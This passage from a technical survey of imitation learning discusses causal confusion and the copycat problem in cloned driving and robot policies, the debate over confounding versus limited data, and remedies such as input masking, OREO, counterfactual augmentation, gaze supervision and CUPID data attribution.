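| History, weighted frames | 43.4% | 36.8% |

With the speed input, weighting the frames only brought the policy with history back to the level of the policy without history. Wen and colleagues suggest that the earlier frames added little because speed was probably the main information missing from a single image. Without the speed input, history was useful, and weighting made it more useful. The weighted policies also had lower errors at the moments of change and slightly higher errors elsewhere when they received the speed. Because changes are rare, their overall error on held-out recordings was slightly higher.

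Performance depends heavily on which frames get more weight. With the speed input, a policy trained with a standard boosting method, which repeatedly raises the weight of the frames the policy gets wrong, succeeded in only 3.0% of episodes. Weighting frames by how rare the action was gave 20.3%, worse than no weighting. When the weights on the moments of change were too large, the policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that their method would give high weights to recording errors, because a copying network can't predict those either.

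### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still design driving systems around this fault. In *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a network controls a simulated car's throttle, brakes and steering 20 times a second. The researchers found that they had to remove acceleration from the network's inputs because it largely reveals the last command, but they kept the speed and the rate of turning. When the gearbox shifts up, the engine briefly stops driving the wheels and acceleration drops. A network that had learned to copy the previous command would respond to the low acceleration with a gentle command, which would keep the acceleration low.

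Their tests only partly support the importance of this change. Restoring the acceleration input, along with a turning-rate calculation that leaked information about the future, did not significantly lower the driving score. Training the network to clone the expert's commands did lower it significantly, although this version had the smallest error on recorded commands. But it also lacked some of the training against disturbances, so copying previous actions may not be why it drove worse.

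Other recent work describes the same problem in systems that plan a car's path from camera images. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), planners rely too heavily on the car's own motion, so a fast car may keep going when an obstacle suddenly appears. The paper proposes a design that processes the scene and the car's motion separately. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a useful stress test that gives the planner a false speed of either zero or 100 metres per second. A planner that only continues its current motion would follow the false reading, while one that also uses the images could detect the contradiction. The planner proposed in that paper still performed well under this test.

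*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between good open-loop and poor closed-loop results to causal confusion more generally. Its method takes more of the training signal from what the system perceives and less from the expert's path. It completed 48.64% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, while the system in *Beyond Planning* completed 71.7%. Neither figure measures copying, since a system can fail a route for many other reasons. The false-speed test is more informative because it changes only the suspected cue.

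### Robot policies with long memories

Robot arms need history for some tasks, such as putting exactly two scoops of something into a bowl. Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether these policies still copy. Like Wen and colleagues, they trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, and calculated

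ratio = (prediction error for the expert's actions) / (prediction error for the policy's actions)

A ratio above 1 indicates copying. In three simulated tasks, older policies that predict a single best action had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault: their ratios were roughly 0.1 to 0.01, so their successive actions were less closely connected than the expert's.

Diffusion policies nevertheless did clearly worse with history than without it, while the older policies did not. Copying the last action therefore can't explain the drop. The remedy from Torne and colleagues is also the opposite of the adversary's, since they train the policy to retain information about its past actions by predicting them along with its future ones. On average this tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

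Results on real robots were less favourable. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies for a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. One policy received a few past frames that a separate vision-language model selected because they showed an important event, such as a drawer opening.

| Task | Current frame only | Selected past frames | History | History, also predicting past actions |
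|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scooping marshmallows | 40.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 0.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Stacking a puzzle | 6.5% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 52.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 53.6% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

On average, policies given ordinary history did no better than policies given none, even though the tasks can't be solved reliably without it. In the marshmallow task, the policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. It was repeating the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what the camera showed. This resembles the copycat problem, but the policy copies a whole routine rather than just its last action.

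In simulation, Sobol Mark and colleagues found less damage when the policy had to predict more actions at once. They tested how well a policy's internal features tracked its progress in entering a password. When the policy moved from expert recordings to its own behaviour, the tracking error grew 7.2-fold if it had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9-fold if it had learned to predict 50. This may be partly because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next step but usually a poor one for 50 steps ahead. Many modern robot policies predict sequences of actions, so they may have some protection that the clones of 2019 and 2020 lacked.

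Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that long histories are less harmful than earlier papers claim. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies on simulated tasks, with histories of up to 80 frames and datasets half, equal to or twice the usual size. The policies lifted an object equally well with any length of history. In two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square onto a peg, longer histories lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank as data increased. On a real robot, a policy with a history of 92 frames learned a version of the marshmallow task from 100 demonstrations.

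The network's design made a large difference. A design that Torne and colleagues had also used failed in many of these tests, sometimes completely, while one that processes each past frame separately did much better. Agarwal and colleagues think this could explain some of the earlier criticism of long histories. They also found that part of the benefit attributed to predicting past actions came from training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it, which was another step in the same training recipe. Sobol Mark and colleagues had found that freezing this part made performance worse, so the effect seems to depend on the task or the rest of the design.

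Agarwal and colleagues' long-history policies, when they failed, mostly did so by handling the object badly. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and then return it to the side it came from. Policies that managed both pushes usually chose the correct side. But with little data, many long-history policies could not complete the pushes, even though short-history policies could. This looks more like overfitting than like a policy that ignores the scene and repeats its previous action.

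The difficulty persists in recent work. Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Workspace Models* that large robot policies still use one frame or a short series of frames. In a simple test, their agent had to reach −1 or +1 by a certain time but saw the correct target only once, at a random moment. It succeeded less often the longer it had to remember the target, and adding demonstrations seemed to bring diminishing returns. In their simulated and real robot tasks, a diffusion policy that received every past frame never succeeded. Neither set of tests measured whether the policy was copying its previous actions, and Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies.

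## Whether the fault lies in causality or in the data, and when more data helps

Researchers also disagree about whether failures like the copycat problem have anything to do with causality. This matters in practice because collecting more recordings will help if there are too few, but if the recordings lack something the expert relied on, more of the same kind will lack it too.

### The causal argument

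De Haan and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Only some features of what the expert sees cause her action. In the driving example, the pedestrian does and the brake light doesn't.
2. The previous moment influences every feature of the present one and, through the true causes, the expert's action as well. Features that aren't causes can therefore still correlate with the action.
3. Once the learned policy takes over, its own actions shape the previous moment, so these correlations can change.
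4. The expert's response to the true causes stays the same.

They conclude that a policy has to rely on the true causes alone to be as robust as possible.

Such a policy should match p(action | do(state)), the probability that the expert would take an action if she were placed in that state. Ordinary cloning matches p(action | state), how often she took the action when the state came up in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in the states as an intervention, so a policy that matches p(action | do(state)) everywhere is safe from all such shifts. They prove that a model can match p(action | do(state)) for every state and action only if it has identified the right causes. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies.

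### The objection that nothing is hidden

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply that these tasks contain no confounder in the strict sense, because the learner can observe everything that influenced the expert. If so, p(action | do(state)) and p(action | state) are equal.

That seems to contradict the brake light example, where the two probabilities were far apart. The difference is that the earlier comparison considered the light alone, while a state also includes the road. Take an invented recording with 30 stops, in which the light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after she stops:

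| Road | Light | Frames | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Off | 8,970 | Doesn't brake |
| Pedestrian | Off | 30 | Brakes |
| Pedestrian | On | 970 | Brakes |
| Clear | On | 30 | Doesn't brake |

The driver brakes in 97% of the frames with the light on, although switching it on by hand would not change her usual braking rate of 10%. She always brakes for a pedestrian and never brakes on a clear road, whether or not the light is on. If a model fits all four combinations of pedestrian and light, its predictions cannot depend on the light.

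Spencer and colleagues conclude that cloning will recover the expert's policy given unlimited data, full coverage of the possible states and a sufficiently capable model. Real training does not meet these conditions. A policy that follows the light is wrong in only 60 of the 10,000 frames, so it can outscore one that reads the road imperfectly, just as copying the last action did at the traffic light. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data or an inadequate model, made worse by feedback, because the policy's actions change its later inputs. They call this feedback-driven covariate shift, where covariate shift means a change in how often each input occurs.

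### Three regimes

The damage from the feedback depends on the model and on the expert's recordings. In the following table, T is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the policy's error rate on the states used for training. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often the expert did, and u is the largest loss of total reward that one wrong action can cause.

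| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit all the states the learner reaches? | Limit on cloning's extra cost | What achieves about Tε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | 0 with unlimited data | Cloning is enough |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least rarely | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | An expert who labels new states |

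*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the method in the last row. Spencer and colleagues think many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime and need only a simulator.

The car that never starts shows how large C can be. In the human's recording, the light was green and the last action was braking in one frame in 600. If the light is green half the time, the stuck car spends half its frames in that state, so C is 300. The copying policy's error rate on the recording is 2 in 600. With u = 1, the bound TCuε equals T, so it does not rule out a mistake at every step.

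ALICE, the remedy Spencer and colleagues propose, doesn't try to identify causes. One version runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates how much more often the policy visits each recorded state than the expert did, and retrains with those ratios as weights. The frame where the light has just turned green would count 300 times. The copying policy's weighted error would then be 50%, the same as its actual error rate when it drives.

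They also report that cloning does well on common benchmarks. With 25 expert episodes, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 on MountainCar, compared with the expert's −99.6. They say that better optimisation and different models also gave reasonable results in experiments where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning. However, the benchmark scores don't show how well cloning performs when the previous action is an added input.

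A later analysis, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), gives a guarantee for cloning with the standard logarithmic loss that doesn't get worse with longer episodes. For a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, it bounds the distance between the episodes the clone produces and those the expert produces:

squared distance ≤ 2 ln(number of candidate policies / δ) / n

n is the number of recorded episodes and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. But the distance is averaged over the kinds of episode in the recordings, and in the skewed maze dataset a corner-seeking policy differs from the expert in only about 3% of episodes.

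### Both accounts applied to the maze

The agent's picture of the maze includes the cheese, so by Spencer and colleagues' criterion there is no confounder. If someone moved the cheese by hand, the expert's next step would be the same as in a recording with the cheese already in that place. The 200 varied-goal episodes contain such recordings, though not for every maze.

The causal account is still right that a robust policy must follow the cheese wherever it is. But the test for causes that failed in MountainCar would fail here too. De Haan and colleagues point out that a goal that stays put violates faithfulness. The previous picture already reveals where the cheese is, so the test would wrongly rule out the cheese's position as a cause.

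Neither account was designed for quite this failure, since both emphasise shifts that the policy causes itself, and the mouse doesn't move the cheese.

On either account, the kind of data matters more than the amount:

| Episodes added | Fixed-goal | Varied-goal | Varied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 200 | 3.2% |
| 6,200 in the same proportions | 12,000 | 400 | 3.2% |
| 6,000 fixed-goal only | 12,000 | 200 | 1.6% |
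| 6,000 varied-goal only | 6,000 | 6,200 | 50.8% |

Adding varied-goal episodes makes the corner a poor predictor, so the agent is less likely to learn to rely on it. Doubling the dataset in the same proportions leaves the corner as reliable as before, but it still helps somewhat because 400 different exceptions are harder to memorise than 200 and show the cheese in more places. Adding only fixed-goal episodes makes the exceptions even rarer. These are predictions, not results from the maze, but in Enduro more data of the same kind did raise the reward.

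### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept that a cloned policy can score well on held-out recordings and then fail in use, and that access to its previous action often makes this worse. Spencer and colleagues also concede that a hidden confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. They are right about the terminology, because nothing is confounded in the strict sense if the learner sees everything the expert used.

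One open empirical question is whether realistic datasets and networks come close enough to the ideal conditions for more data to solve the problem. The evidence is mixed. More demonstrations closed the gap in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks but not in others, and Codevilla and colleagues' cars had more inertia failures when trained on more driving data. An inadequate model could also explain the increase in failures, but collecting more data would still be the wrong remedy for that model.

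The two sides also have different standards of robustness. Spencer and colleagues want a policy that acts well in the states it will reach, and reweighting can be enough to achieve this. De Haan and colleagues want a policy that acts well in any state it might be placed in, which requires relying on the true causes. The maze agent has to meet the stricter standard because the cheese can be anywhere.

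### When more of the same data cannot help

A perfect cue is one such case. If the cheese were always in the corner, more episodes of that kind would never separate the two rules. Nothing would be hidden from the learner, but the data would not cover cases where the cheese is elsewhere.

An expert who knows something the learner can't see causes a different problem. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. The recordings show only the box she opened and what was inside. In 1,000 recordings she might open each box 500 times, and she finds the prize every time:

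P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog, and always opens the one with the prize. An imitator trained on recordings of her choices, but without her knowledge, opens a box at random, predicts a prize with certainty and finds a frog half the time. More recordings would still give an estimated prize probability of 1. Recorded rewards don't help an offline reinforcement learner either, because each box contained a prize every time she opened it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same error in a model of a stock trader who uses non-public data. The model predicts a profit from any trade it makes.

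Ortega and colleagues trace the error to treating one's own action as evidence. When the expert opens box 1, that is good evidence that the prize is there, but the imitator learns nothing about the prize's location from its own choice to open the box. If the imitator can already see where the prize is, as the maze agent can, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is the same whichever of them opens it.

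Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study what happens when the imitator can try repeatedly. One of five levers is correct for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, the learner receives a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong. For illustration, suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each other lever 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The imitator pulls lever 3 and gets a minus. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that lever 3 is correct is

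(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.8) = 69%

If it treats the pull as its own intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.025 drop out, and the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or 6%. The gap widens if it keeps pulling lever 3 and gets nothing but minuses:

| Minuses in a row | Pulls treated as the expert's | Pulls treated as its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 6% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5% |
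| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% |

After each failure, the imitator in the middle column assigns a higher probability to its lever being the right one, because an expert who kept pulling a lever despite bad feedback would probably have had a good reason. This inference is correct for the expert's own pulls, so more recordings of her won't change it.

In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, the offline learner could still repeat its first choice after 2,000 pulls, which made it right one time in five. A small change in the noise could make a failing learner succeed. In the example, if the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time, the first minus would lower the probability for lever 3 to 8%. Learners trained on their own behaviour matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

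The researchers found a similar contrast with simulated robots that had to run at a speed known only to the expert. Giving the cloned policies the last five time steps made them worse, while DAgger showed no such sharp decline. The copycat problem can therefore have a hidden cause in some tasks, even if it has none in the tasks de Haan and colleagues studied.

### Hidden wind

Some influences are hidden from the expert too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both these and the influences the expert can observe in a single framework. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), Swamy and colleagues give the example of a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone off course and distorts the recorded heading.

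Suppose the pilot always tries to correct half of the drone's deviation s. Part of the deviation, z, comes from the drone's previous position, and the rest, u, comes from a gust that is still blowing:

s = z + u

recorded action = −0.5 × s + u

If z and u are independent and each have a variance of 1, cloning by linear regression learns a slope of (−0.5 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 0, so the cloned policy makes no correction, however many flights it learns from.

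The pilot's true rule can still be recovered from the same recordings. The previous position, z, affects the present position, s, but is independent of the new gust. This makes z an instrument, meaning a source of variation that the confounder doesn't affect. Dividing the average of z × action by the average of z × s gives −0.5, the coefficient in the pilot's rule. Swamy and colleagues base two methods on this idea, one of them entirely offline. Both methods require noise that is additive and short-lived enough that an earlier state is independent of it.

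Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In an example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, holidays raise both the price and the sales of airline tickets, so an agent without data on holidays may wrongly learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs could serve as an instrument because they change prices without changing demand.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, test hidden confounding in much larger tasks. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that it can't observe. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In a second task, a humanoid robot has a vibration sensor that hidden tremors disturb. The researchers changed the distribution of the wind or tremors after training. Success rates for behavioural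 cloning were as follows:

| Task | Expert | With the disturbed sensor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The margins of error in the last row are too large to tell which version did better. The versions without the sensor also received a few past time steps, so the sensor isn't the only difference. But for the three other imitation methods whose training they tracked, Tagor and colleagues found that versions with and without the sensor performed almost equally while the disturbance kept its training distribution, and those with the sensor were sometimes ahead. The failure appeared only after the distribution changed, so more recordings in the old wind would probably not have revealed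 it. The method also requires a causal diagram, so someone has to know beforehand that the wind affects the compass.

Even if an agent can see a piece of information during deployment, it may be unable to learn how to use it from recordings that lack it. Suppose a film service's records show that an expert recommended film 1 to 70% of users and film 2 to the rest, but not which of two tastes each user had. If the proportions of the two tastes are unknown, the records fit either way of matching films to tastes, and one of these gives every user the wrong film. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) proves that imitation can fail this badly when the hidden information affects the reward but not how the environment responds. If the hidden information doesn't affect the reward, and the recordings cover every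 case that occurs in deployment, imitation remains possible. The paper also shows that an agent that can interact with the environment and observe the true reward can still use such records to help it reach an optimal policy.

### A correction that cancels the model it should correct

In a recent robotics example, the misleading input is part of the training target itself. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, start with a large pretrained robot model, which they leave unchanged. A small network, the residual head, adds a correction to each action. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and the head learns from the difference:

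target correction = operator's action − base model's action

It seems natural to show the head the base model's action, since that is what it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this turns the task into ordinary behavioural cloning. Write b for the base model's action, h for the operator's and Δ for the head's output. The head's error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a cloned policy that outputs b + Δ. Because the head receives b as input, it can add or subtract b, so each head corresponds to exactly one cloned policy with the same error on every example. The best head is therefore the best clone minus b. This holds for any training set and any loss on the error, so adding more takeovers doesn't remove the equivalence.

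Suppose that in two takeovers the socket is 2 mm to the right. The base model proposes moving 5 mm in the first and 1 mm in the second, and the operator moves 2 mm both times. The head can fit both corrections, −3 and +1, with the formula 2 − b, where b is the base model's proposal, without using the images. If the socket is later 8 mm away and the base model correctly proposes 8 mm, the head subtracts 6 and the robot moves 2 mm, as it would for any other proposal.

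The theorem shows only that the two problems are equivalent. A clone could still work well with enough varied takeovers and a capable head. In practice, the head is small and has only a few takeovers to learn from, mostly in situations too difficult for the much larger base model.

The fix is to withhold the base model's action and give the head only the length of the proposed step, the images and the robot's state. The length doesn't reveal the direction, so the head can't simply cancel the step. This protects in practice, but if the base model is deterministic and the instruction is fixed, a sufficiently powerful head could work out the action from the images and state. The same proof would then apply.

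The most direct test was a simulated task in which a robot had to place a thermal pad on a target:

| Version | Success rate | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Residual head without the base action | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Residual head with the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |

Giving the head the base action as input lowered the success rate below that of the base model alone, although the average overlap was still better. In many failures, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

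On a real robot that plugged three types of connector into a power strip, two hours of human takeovers raised the average success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the base model with the same amount of human work raised it to 20.0%. Each method had only ten trials per connector, and this comparison didn't include a head that received the base action. In other simulated tasks, success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points across three kinds of base model. One of these was GPT-6 Astra, which received the operator's corrections in its prompt and had no residual head, so its gains don't test the theorem.

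## Remedies that change the input or select the data

Active sampling changes only how often training uses each transition, not the recordings or the agent's input. Other remedies hide part of the input, make new recordings from old ones or throw some away. These remedies differ a lot in what the designer has to know or supply.

### Deleting a known cue

A designer who knows which cue is misleading can remove it from the input, as when the dashboard was masked in the braking example. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* using CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the cart and the pole. They added eight more, which gave clues to the best action during training but were random noise in the test. One agent received all 12 numbers, while the other, called CausalPPO, received only the original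 four. The table gives their average returns.

| Pole | All 12 inputs, training | All 12 inputs, test | Four inputs, training | Four inputs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The researchers chose CausalPPO's four inputs by hand, so despite its name, the method doesn't identify which inputs are causes. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a known cue can do, but not how to find an unknown one. With the heavy pole, the hints also added 144 points to the score as long as they stayed reliable, so a designer who looked only at training scores would have kept them.

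Deleting a cue fails if the agent also needs it to act, as with a car's speed or the mouse's position in the maze. The mouse has to know where it is relative to the walls and the cheese, and any picture that shows this also shows which way the top-right corner is.

Covering the corner with a blank patch would make the problem worse. It would hide the cheese in all 6,000 fixed-goal episodes, so the agent could fit those recordings only by learning to walk towards the patch.

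### Hiding whole objects at random

If the designer doesn't know which cue is misleading the policy, training can hide different parts of the picture in turn so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called OREO. Unlike the search over input subsets by de Haan and colleagues, OREO needs no trial runs or expert to answer questions.

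OREO first trains a network to compress each picture into a grid of codes from a list of 512 and to rebuild the picture from them. Parts of the picture that look alike tend to get the same or similar codes, such as the paddles in Pong or the carrots in the game Gopher. OREO then trains the policy by behavioural cloning. For each training picture, it drops every code with a probability of 50% and sets all grid positions with a dropped code to zero:

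loss = −ln π(expert's action | features ⊙ mask)

Ordinary dropout, a standard way to limit overfitting, hides each unit independently. Suppose a printed digit covers four grid positions. Dropout at 50% would hide all four in at most one picture in 16, so the policy could usually still detect the digit. If the four positions share a code, OREO hides all four together in half of the pictures.

Park, Seo and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human.

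| Method | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| De Haan and colleagues' method, without trial runs | 71.7% | 36.2% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Dropping random blocks | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

The mean improved much more than the median, so a few games account for much of the gain. The score rose from 241 to 523 in Enduro but fell from 292 to 181 in Asterix. OREO also did worse than the simpler dropping methods with only five demonstrations, probably because that was too little data to learn good codes.

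In the same study, a policy cloned from ordinary Pong images relied on a cue that the researchers had not planted, the score display. It played badly when they covered the display, although the score has no bearing on how to hit the ball. A policy trained with the display covered played well whether the display was covered or visible.

During training, OREO hides useful and misleading objects alike, such as the ball and the score in Pong, but the policy sees every object again when it plays. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that OREO only weakens the policy's attention to the misleading cue and doesn't eliminate it.

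### Varying the starting state

Pfrommer and colleagues instead try to identify the cue and remove it completely. Their method requires control over how each demonstration starts and access to the true state of the system, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle.

In the middle of a recording, almost everything correlates with everything else because it all has a shared past. The first frame has no past. If the designer also sets the starting state at random, nothing else can have influenced it. The procedure is as follows:

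1. Train a network to compress pictures into a few numbers, each of which should describe one thing.
2. Record the expert from many random starting states.
3. For each number, look for a state variable that is statistically related both to that number in the first frame and to one of the expert's first few actions.
4. If there is no such variable, mask the number, then train the policy by cloning.

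In one version of CartPole, a coloured square shows the force that the expert last applied. At the start, no force has been applied yet, so the colour gives no information about the cart or the pole. The measured dependence between the colour and each state variable stayed below 0.001, on a scale from −0.5 to 1, and the method masked the colour.

The random start matters because a simulator's random seed might otherwise affect both the colour and the pole's angle. The two would then correlate, and the method would keep the square.

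Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the method never masks a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert isn't misled by the cue and responds in the same way at every moment. The method may still keep some misleading cues. For example, it would keep a speedometer reading, even if a policy used it wrongly, because the reading reflects the car's true speed, which affects the driver's actions.

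Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. In both tasks, the masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning. In CartPole, it did nearly as well as a policy trained on pictures in which a person had covered the cue. They attribute the remaining gap in Reacher to numbers that still mixed the cue with useful information. More complex pictures would make this problem harder.

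### Recombining recorded scenes

A third option breaks the correlation by making new data. If a cabinet is open in every recording of a robot opening a microwave, a program can take the closed cabinet from another recording and put it into the scene. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, called CAIAC.

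The program must not swap an object that the robot is moving, because the new scene would then be physically impossible. CAIAC therefore trains a network to predict the next state of each object and measures how much the robot's action affects it:

influence on object j = average over actions a of D[P(next state of j | s, a), P(next state of j | s)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. If the robot is pulling the microwave door, knowing the action changes the prediction for the door but not for the cabinet. CAIAC treats an object as swappable if the action's influence on it is below a threshold. It replaces the cabinet's present and next states with a matching pair from another recording and keeps the robot's action unchanged.

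Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where the recordings show only a few fixed sequences of tasks. In the tests, each object not part of the task started in a random state half the time.

| Task | Success without new scenes | Success with CAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the kettle | 7% | 81% |
| Opening the microwave | 1% | 75% |
| Sliding the cabinet open | 7% | 14% |
| Turning on the burner | 1% | 13% |
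| Switching on the light | 0% | 1% |
| Opening the hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% |

The last four tasks remained hard, probably because the recordings don't show the arm doing them from its usual starting position, and swapping objects doesn't create new arm movements.

In another experiment, which used offline reinforcement learning, a robot had to lift one of four cubes. The cubes always lay in a line in the recordings but were scattered in the test. The agent trained with CAIAC had a high success rate, while the other agents did poorly. This result is encouraging for cases where the cue is the position of objects.

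CAIAC requires the designer to supply a list of the objects and their states, and the objects must rarely affect each other. If a kettle stood on a tray, swapping only the tray would leave the kettle in mid-air. The method also doesn't check whether the robot would affect an object in its new place, so the researchers accept a small share of impossible scenes.

### Using the demonstrator's knowledge

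The person giving the demonstration usually knows what matters, but the recorded actions don't show it. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker to collect some of this information. For each frame, it turns the points where the player looked into a mask with bright, blurred spots. It includes fainter spots from the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have seen and look ahead to what they will need. The network then trains on

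loss = cloning loss + λ × average of (network's activity − gaze mask)²

The second term trains the network to be active where the person looked and inactive elsewhere. Only training requires an eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. The table shows the average improvement over behavioural cloning.

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action printed on screen |
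|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Both | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Using gaze worked no better than OREO in the ordinary games but much better in those with the printed action, probably because the players had no reason to look at it. *GABRIL* also reports gains of about 8% over cloning in simulated driving, both on routes from the recordings and on new ones. The method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the recordings, though this was tested in just two games.

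Gaze shows where a person looked but not what they noticed there, and people sometimes look at irrelevant things. The method also isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the picture.

In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the demonstrator more directly what matters. The person attaches physical markers to the relevant objects and describes the task in words, such as "pick up the cup". In their example, a bowl always stands to the left of the cup, so a robot could learn to reach beside the bowl. Some of the comparison methods did learn to focus on the bowl, and those robots could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

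CIVIL uses the markers and the words to filter the camera images and to train a small set of features that describe what the person considered relevant. The policy acts on those features and, after training, has to find the relevant objects without markers.

Dai and colleagues report that CIVIL succeeded more often than the other methods, especially in new situations. Robots trained by ordinary users also did better with CIVIL, given the same teaching time. This suggests that time spent on markers and explanations can help more than the same time spent on further demonstrations. But the demonstrator has to know what matters and be able to point it out, which is easier for a cup than for the right amount of force.

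### Removing the demonstrations behind failures

CUPID (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each demonstration affected the trained policy's success, without retraining the policy for each one. It requires trial runs of the policy and a record of which ones succeeded, but nobody has to know the cue or explain the task.

The calculation starts with a single recorded step, in which the expert took action *a* in state *s*, and a single step of a trial run, in which the policy took action *a′* in state *s′*. If the recorded step had counted slightly more in training, would the policy have been more likely to take *a′*? The estimate is

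influence = −∇ln π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last factor is the gradient of the cloning loss on the recorded step, which shows how that step pushes on the network's weights. H is the curvature of the total training loss around the final weights, so multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this push into the change in weights it would cause. The first factor shows whether that change makes *a′* more likely.

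CUPID adds up these influences over all steps of the demonstration and all steps of a trial run. It multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then averages over the runs:

score = average over runs of [R / T × sum of influences]

R is the +1 or −1, and T is the number of steps in an episode. The formula follows from the standard reinforcement learning result that the gradient of the expected return equals the average of R times the gradients of ln π for the actions taken.

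Suppose that 11 of 25 trial runs succeed. One demonstration's summed influence, after dividing by T, is 0.1 in each successful run and 0.3 in each failed one. Its score is (11 × 0.1 − 14 × 0.3) / 25, or −0.12. Another demonstration's influence is 0.3 in each successful run and −0.1 in each failed one, so its score is +0.19. CUPID would remove the first demonstration before the second.

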